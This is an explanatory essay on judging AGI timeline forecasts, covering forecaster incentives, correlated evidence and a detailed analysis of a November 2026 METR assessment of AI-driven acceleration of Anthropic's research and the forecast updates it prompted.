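Company leaders need investors and recruits, and both are easier to attract if people believe AGI is close. One reader of Todd's March 2025 essay, *The case for AGI by 2030*, wrote that hype is part of these leaders' job and asked why anyone trusts them more than cryptocurrency executives talking about cryptocurrency. The best reason to trust them is that they see their models months before anyone else. This helps them forecast next year's products, and Todd found that those forecasts were only slightly too early. It helps much less with AGI, which nobody has seen. Elon Musk, for example, wrongly predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

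Many safety advocates chose their work because they expected AGI soon, so a survey of them will find short timelines. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. An advocate may also think that warning people five years too early is much better than warning them a year too late. This can be a good reason to act on a short timeline, but it isn't evidence for one. Lifland and colleagues say they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views when choosing numbers for their model. They tried to choose the numbers without looking at the results, although Lifland saw some of them.

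Skeptics also have reputations and audiences to protect. When Eric Schmidt made a bold prediction about AI and mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few who saw the breakthroughs coming. Someone who has spent years explaining why language models can't reason puts their reputation and audience at risk by announcing that they can. Superforecasters have a less self-interested reason to predict later dates. They built their records on geopolitics, where predicting little change is usually right.

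A forecaster's incentives affect how much we learn from a forecast, even though they don't make it false. Suppose a company leader would have a 90% chance of predicting AGI within three years if it were coming by then, and a 70% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 1.3, so someone who thought AGI that soon was 30% likely should go up to only 36% after hearing the prediction. If a prominent skeptic would have a 30% chance of conceding that AGI is that close if it were true, and a 5% chance if it weren't, the ratio is 6, and the same person should go up from 30% to 72% after hearing the concession. If the skeptic has looked at the evidence and doesn't concede, that person should go down to 24%.

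By that standard, Kokotajlo's longer timelines in 2025 were more informative than his shorter ones in 2026, because his reputation rests on a story about 2027.

### Five forecasters who read the same report

Forecasters can also lean the same way because they have read the same thing. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) thinks the huge coverage of *AI 2027*, including a very popular video by Wiblin's own organization, helped shift the mood in spring 2025.

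Suppose a reader gives short timelines a 30% chance and then sees five respected forecasters shorten theirs. All five cite the same report on a new model. The report is like the unreliable test in the earlier worked example. Its likelihood ratio is 3 if it is sound, and about 2.1 after allowing for the chance that it is worthless.

| What the five forecasters have | Combined likelihood ratio | Reader's new forecast |
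|---|---|---|
| Five separate reports, with unrelated flaws | 39 | 94% |
| One report, which all five checked and found sound | 3 | 56% |
| One report, which all five repeated | 2.1 | 47% |
| One report, which the reader had already counted | 1 | 30% |

A reader who counts five forecasters repeating one report as five independent findings ends up almost certain of something whose probability is close to 50%. The second row shows that agreement about one report can still be useful evidence. If the forecasters reran the analysis and would have caught any flaw, the reader no longer needs to allow for the report being worthless. But even a hundred careful checkers couldn't push the forecast past 56%, since they would only be confirming the same result.

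Real forecasters are somewhere between copies and strangers. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n equally good forecasts is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five forecasters are worth 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 1.25. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,900 people behind the Metaculus median would be worth two. Nobody knows the true correlation for AGI, but it is probably higher than for ordinary questions, because forecasters have so few measurements to share.

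On ordinary questions, crowds help. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Choosing the right crowd can help even more. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting systems with a team of ten professionals. The ten best systems together almost tied with the professionals, trailing by 0.26 points per question, while all 274 systems together trailed by 12.

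A reader can tell how many independent pieces of evidence a group of AGI forecasters has by looking at the reasons they give. If five forecasters all cite the same graph, it is better to study the graph once and ask each of them what they believed before they saw it.

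## Applying the steps to the forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, many forecasters read the same report, METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was published on the 5th. By the 10th, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) into 2027, citing the assessment as its biggest single reason. Most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion is secret.

### What METR found

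According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they never tried the unreleased models. But Anthropic told them when each model had become available to most of its staff, so they could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

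Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis of AECI | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
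| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is too narrow to use alone, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

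The estimate also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before. Suppose its score used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, an apparent speed-up of 1.9. If the earlier pace was unusually slow and the normal pace was 13 points, the true speed-up is about 1.5. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the ways it could be wrong. It offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

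METR's time horizons don't obviously show the same speed-up. The longest horizon doubled every 3.3 months in the year to February 2026, when it reached 12 hours. At 1.9 times that pace, it would have reached nearly 200 hours by September, but the reported figure was about 40. However, if the February model's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the low end of METR's interval, the doubling time fell from 5 months to 2.4, a twofold speed-up. The horizons are therefore too imprecise to confirm or refute the AECI result. They also describe the industry's best public models, while AECI includes Anthropic's internal ones.

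METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed on the share. One researcher said they try far more ideas now that each no longer takes a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

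AI was still mostly helping people do research. METR reports that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

### Weighing evidence that nobody outside can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

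Readers therefore have to treat the conclusion as expert testimony. The redactions removed METR's reasons, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, so Anthropic couldn't have changed a finding of 1.2 to 2 by deleting text. Anthropic had more influence over what METR saw, because it could decline individual requests, and halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

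METR is largely but not fully independent. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens, and it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and a finding deserves more weight when it contradicts the researchers' expectations. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.)

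Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But dramatic acceleration caused by AI would meet a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In August its public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic therefore chose public wording that made the acceleration sound smaller.

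METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it now, and the company wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The threshold is progress at twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much. But METR compared recent progress with an average that may include a slow period, so METR could be right that the pace has doubled even if Anthropic hasn't met the threshold.

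Publishing the redacted material might not resolve much of the uncertainty, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and both its researchers and Anthropic's remain significantly uncertain. An outsider can reasonably adopt METR's estimate of a doubling, with its full range of 1.3 to 3. The 80% figure deserves much less confidence, because METR calls it a guess and Anthropic redacted nearly all of the reasons for it.

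### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The day after the assessment came out, Cotra worked backward from doubled progress to the labor uplift that would explain it.

As in the earlier calculation, if algorithms normally account for half of overall progress, they must improve three times as fast to double it. If they account for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

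Because Cotra weights labor and experiment compute about equally, the uplift has to be the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9. But several months of faster progress have already used up many of the easy ideas, so sustaining the pace takes more help than starting it did. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, though substantially higher or lower values are still plausible.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that the company could have achieved the same uplift by hiring any number of people. If the acceleration compounds, her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

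Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls. The match is weak evidence because the polls measure uplift poorly. The better evidence points to an uplift between 1.5 and 3, after adjusting OpenAI's survey figure of about 1.3 for the help its researchers already got from GPT-5.2. Some step in the chain of reasoning is therefore probably wrong. Either AI causes less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or researchers got more of some other input that Cotra's calculation assumes stayed on its old trend.

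### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result, since a 1.9-fold acceleration adds 0.9 to the original speed and 80% of that is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. They estimate that 1.7 puts events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

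The result was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model. In August the group had written that better modeling and evidence made it "somewhat more confident" in its forecasts. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of them, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

The group's model simulates many futures, each with different assumptions about quantities such as how easily AI labor replaces compute. To update its forecast, the group kept only the futures that matched METR's estimate for November 2026. The median date for SAR in those futures is February 2027.

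That date gets later if the simulations must also match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May, because most simulations that reach 1.7 by November grow faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. Even that rise is very fast, with the excess over 1 doubling every 3.3 months.

Lifland and colleagues also made several simpler forecasts.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
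| Extend the labor uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. For uplift per index point, the December date assumes the staff's reports are accurate, and the July date assumes AI did almost no useful research a year ago.

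Based on this, the group forecast SAR for 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them extend data from one company and two use the same staff reports. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if better software can keep accelerating AI research without more hardware, which is a large part of what people disagree about. Mowshowitz quotes Todd, who also extrapolates the automation data and finds near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Todd used the same graph, so his estimate isn't additional confirmation.

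A more basic problem is that filtering assumes METR's figure is correct and the model's simulations include the right explanation. If something outside the model caused part of the acceleration, filtering wrongly attributes that part to AI. The surviving simulations will be those in which AI is unusually good at speeding up research, so they will predict too much acceleration for 2027. The group looked for reasons why its model had been wrong, but described that analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. It published quickly because it considered the matter urgent.

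### Did Anthropic's researchers just get more compute?

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then changed position within three weeks. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. Using Greenblatt's model, Tadepalli calculates that experiment compute at twice its usual trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 even if AI's help did not change.

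Anthropic would also have had a good reason to provide that compute. A company should keep adding experiment compute until another chip would be worth no more than it costs. In Greenblatt's formula, the value of another chip depends on the ratio of labor to compute. If AI makes researchers three times as productive and chips cost the same as before, the company should triple its experiment compute to restore the ratio.

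In Tadepalli's follow-up of 28 November, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. Greenblatt's formula gives labor 55% of the credit and compute 45% when both grow by the same factor. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, this divides METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

The argument cuts AI's share and also removes most of the conflict between METR's assessment and the studies of labor uplift. The table shows how much uplift an acceleration of 1.7 requires, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

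| What happened at Anthropic | Uplift needed if algorithms are half of progress | If they are two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Only labor grew faster, with Cotra's equal weights | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Only labor grew faster, with Greenblatt's weights | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Experiment compute grew in step with labor | 2.4 | 2.1 |

An uplift of 2.1 to 2.4 is well within the range that the better studies support. But this explanation requires Anthropic's experiment compute to have reached more than twice its usual trend, and nobody has published a figure for it. The interviews provide some indirect support. One researcher told METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and another described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones worked.

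The assumption that another chip costs the same as the last is doubtful, because Anthropic may have to take chips from training or from paying customers. Barlark reports that this cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute to bring AI's share back to 80%. AI's share would also be 80% if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, perhaps because it was slow to reassign chips. Tadepalli would be shocked by that, since how to divide up compute is one of a frontier lab's most important decisions. But chips were scarce in 2026, so a steep rise in their cost to the company isn't far-fetched.

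Some of the dispute is about what to count as caused by AI. If Anthropic gave its researchers more compute only because AI had made them more productive, then in a sense AI caused the whole increase, and METR may have counted it that way. Tadepalli considers this the charitable reading.

The two sources of progress affect a forecast differently, though. Suppose Anthropic raised the share of its compute that goes to experiments from 30% to 60%. That would double its experiment compute, but it couldn't double the share again, because only 40% of its compute would be left to shift. Once that share stops rising, experiment compute can grow only as fast as the company acquires chips. METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, so this limit may not matter before SAR if SAR arrives in 2027. It matters more for forecasts that extend into 2028.

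### Google DeepMind's return

Tadepalli's next piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis had argued that Google DeepMind had dropped out of the leading group because it was losing reinforcement learning staff and using its compute badly. Six months before Tadepalli wrote, its public models were also far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but by November its new Gemini models were competing with the best. Its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If fast progress now depended on a powerful internal model, a company with a weaker one should have fallen further behind.

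The recovery has other possible explanations. Google has a great deal of compute, and catching up is usually easier than leading, since rivals' products show which approaches work. Google DeepMind may also still be behind on unreleased models, as Tadepalli accepts. If a recovery like this is 30% likely when AI assistance now decides who leads, and 50% likely when it doesn't, someone who started with even odds would lower their estimate that AI assistance decides who leads to about 38%.

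This is a reason to doubt that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, but it does little to support longer timelines. A third frontier company that is improving quickly, by whatever means, makes the industry more likely to reach SAR early.

### A faster researcher is not yet a general one

METR studied the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project also treats METR's findings as evidence about TED-AI, because in its model the step from SAR to TED-AI is one more research problem that better AI researchers will solve faster. Tadepalli objects that people with long timelines dispute this step. They expect it to depend on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about that.

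The disagreement has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose SAR has a 75% chance of arriving in 2027. To give TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, a forecaster must also think TED-AI has a 67% chance of following SAR within the same year. Lowering that second estimate to 10% reduces the chance of TED-AI before 2028 to 7.5%.

An earlier SAR would bring TED-AI forward too if the step between them takes a fixed time, even a long one. If TED-AI needs five years of work after SAR, and SAR comes a year earlier, TED-AI also comes a year earlier. But if that work depends on hospitals, factories and offices producing data at their own speed, it can start now, and an earlier SAR may not help. The AI-run café in Stockholm is better evidence of which case is right than anything in the assessment.

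Tadepalli thinks a step that depends on "fuzzy" tasks is plausible but doesn't claim to have studied it closely. On its own, the objection doesn't change the SAR forecast, but it removes most of the reason for moving a TED-AI forecast into 2027.

### Who should have been surprised?

Tadepalli also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". When METR's assessment appeared, some people posted that it made them feel physically ill. Under the averaging rule, anyone who shortens their timeline on learning that AI greatly speeds up research should lengthen it on learning the reverse. Two results of the second kind came out the same month, but neither caused as much excitement. OpenAI's researchers gave answers that imply an uplift of only about 1.3 over GPT-5.2, and Google DeepMind caught up.

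Unequal reactions can still be rational, because a less expected result should move a forecast further. METR's assessment was more surprising than OpenAI's survey, and METR had far better access than outsiders usually get. An individual forecaster has a problem only if the reassuring results didn't move their forecast at all.

Mowshowitz made only minor updates and was surprised that anyone made large ones. People at the AI companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz thinks people who updated a lot were probably right to, but must have made a mistake beforehand. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

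Part of the difference comes from which models people had been watching. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. That explanation no longer works when Anthropic's internal models are included. A forecaster who had followed only the public models had good reason to learn something from METR.

How much a surprising report should change someone's mind also depends on whether they trust the report more than the forecast it contradicts. Suppose a flawed report would still have put AI's effect at about 1.7 one time in five. The table gives the chance that the 1.7 is real, given that the report has appeared.

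| Chance the forecaster gave to a real 1.7-fold effect beforehand | If they think 10% of such reports are flawed | If they think 30% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 64% | 32% |
| 20% | 90% | 70% |
| 50% | 96% | 85% |

Someone who fully trusted the most aggressive August forecast, and thought METR had a 30% chance of being badly wrong, should have concluded that METR's report was probably mistaken. The AI Futures Project instead concluded that its own model was mistaken, which is defensible because Anthropic had hinted in August at a speed-up not far below 2. But that conclusion leaves little reason to trust the February 2027 date, which comes from the same model after filtering. The simpler extrapolations don't have this weakness and mostly give later dates.

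Mowshowitz belongs near the bottom row, where the report is almost certainly right and contains little news.

### Anthropic's training delay

The 2027 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down substantially. Chan and Huamani report that in September, while METR was still doing its research, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to "slow the pace". On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

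A six-week delay in training delays AGI by less than six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the run should start with better methods, and other companies haven't stopped. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The 14-day wait also slows research only slightly at first. If a new model arrives every three months and makes research 15% faster than the last one did, waiting 14 days loses about two days of progress per model, or about a week per year. The loss would grow if each model were a much bigger improvement on the last, as the AI Futures Project expects in 2027.

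These measures are too small to invalidate the forecasts' assumption, but they make it more likely that a company or government will take one that is large enough. If a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push TED-AI past 2027, the AI Futures Project's range of 35–65% falls to roughly 25–45%.

### Large, small and no updates

Kokotajlo's August forecast is a useful starting point because it is public. It gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, about 26 months after METR's assessment. The forecast already included some acceleration. If it assumed that progress would average 1.5 times the old pace until then, SAR would have been 39 months away at the old pace. The table shows how that date changes under different readings of METR's assessment.

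| What the forecaster concludes | Average pace from now on | New date for SAR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect is about what the old forecast assumed | 1.5 | January 2029 | None |
| AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold, but its effect stops growing | 1.7 | October 2028 | 3 months |
| AI's effect keeps growing quickly | 3 | December 2027 | 13 months |
| AI's effect keeps growing, and SAR is only 30 months of old-pace progress away | 3 | September 2027 | 16 months |

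The measured acceleration accounts for only three months. Most of the rest comes from expecting AI's effect to keep growing. METR didn't measure that growth, although Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The last three months come from deciding that today's models are closer to SAR than they had seemed. The AI Futures Project's filtered simulations include the same change. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September. This could be right, but there is reason for caution because the models did poorly in METR's November tests of judgment.

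Someone who gives the four rows chances of 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% should expect SAR about six and a half months earlier than they did in August. A forecaster who accepts Tadepalli's argument about compute would put more weight on the first two rows and might move their forecast by three or four months. A forecaster would have to be fairly sure of the bottom two rows to move by more than a year, as the AI Futures Project did.

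The same forecaster should check which evidence the old date already took into account. The August forecast used Anthropic's earlier staff surveys and the rapid improvement up to Mythos, so the October polls are new data from a source it had already used. Anyone who moved their date in September because of Opus 5.5's estimated speed-up of 1.5 had only to account for the difference between 1.5 and 1.7.
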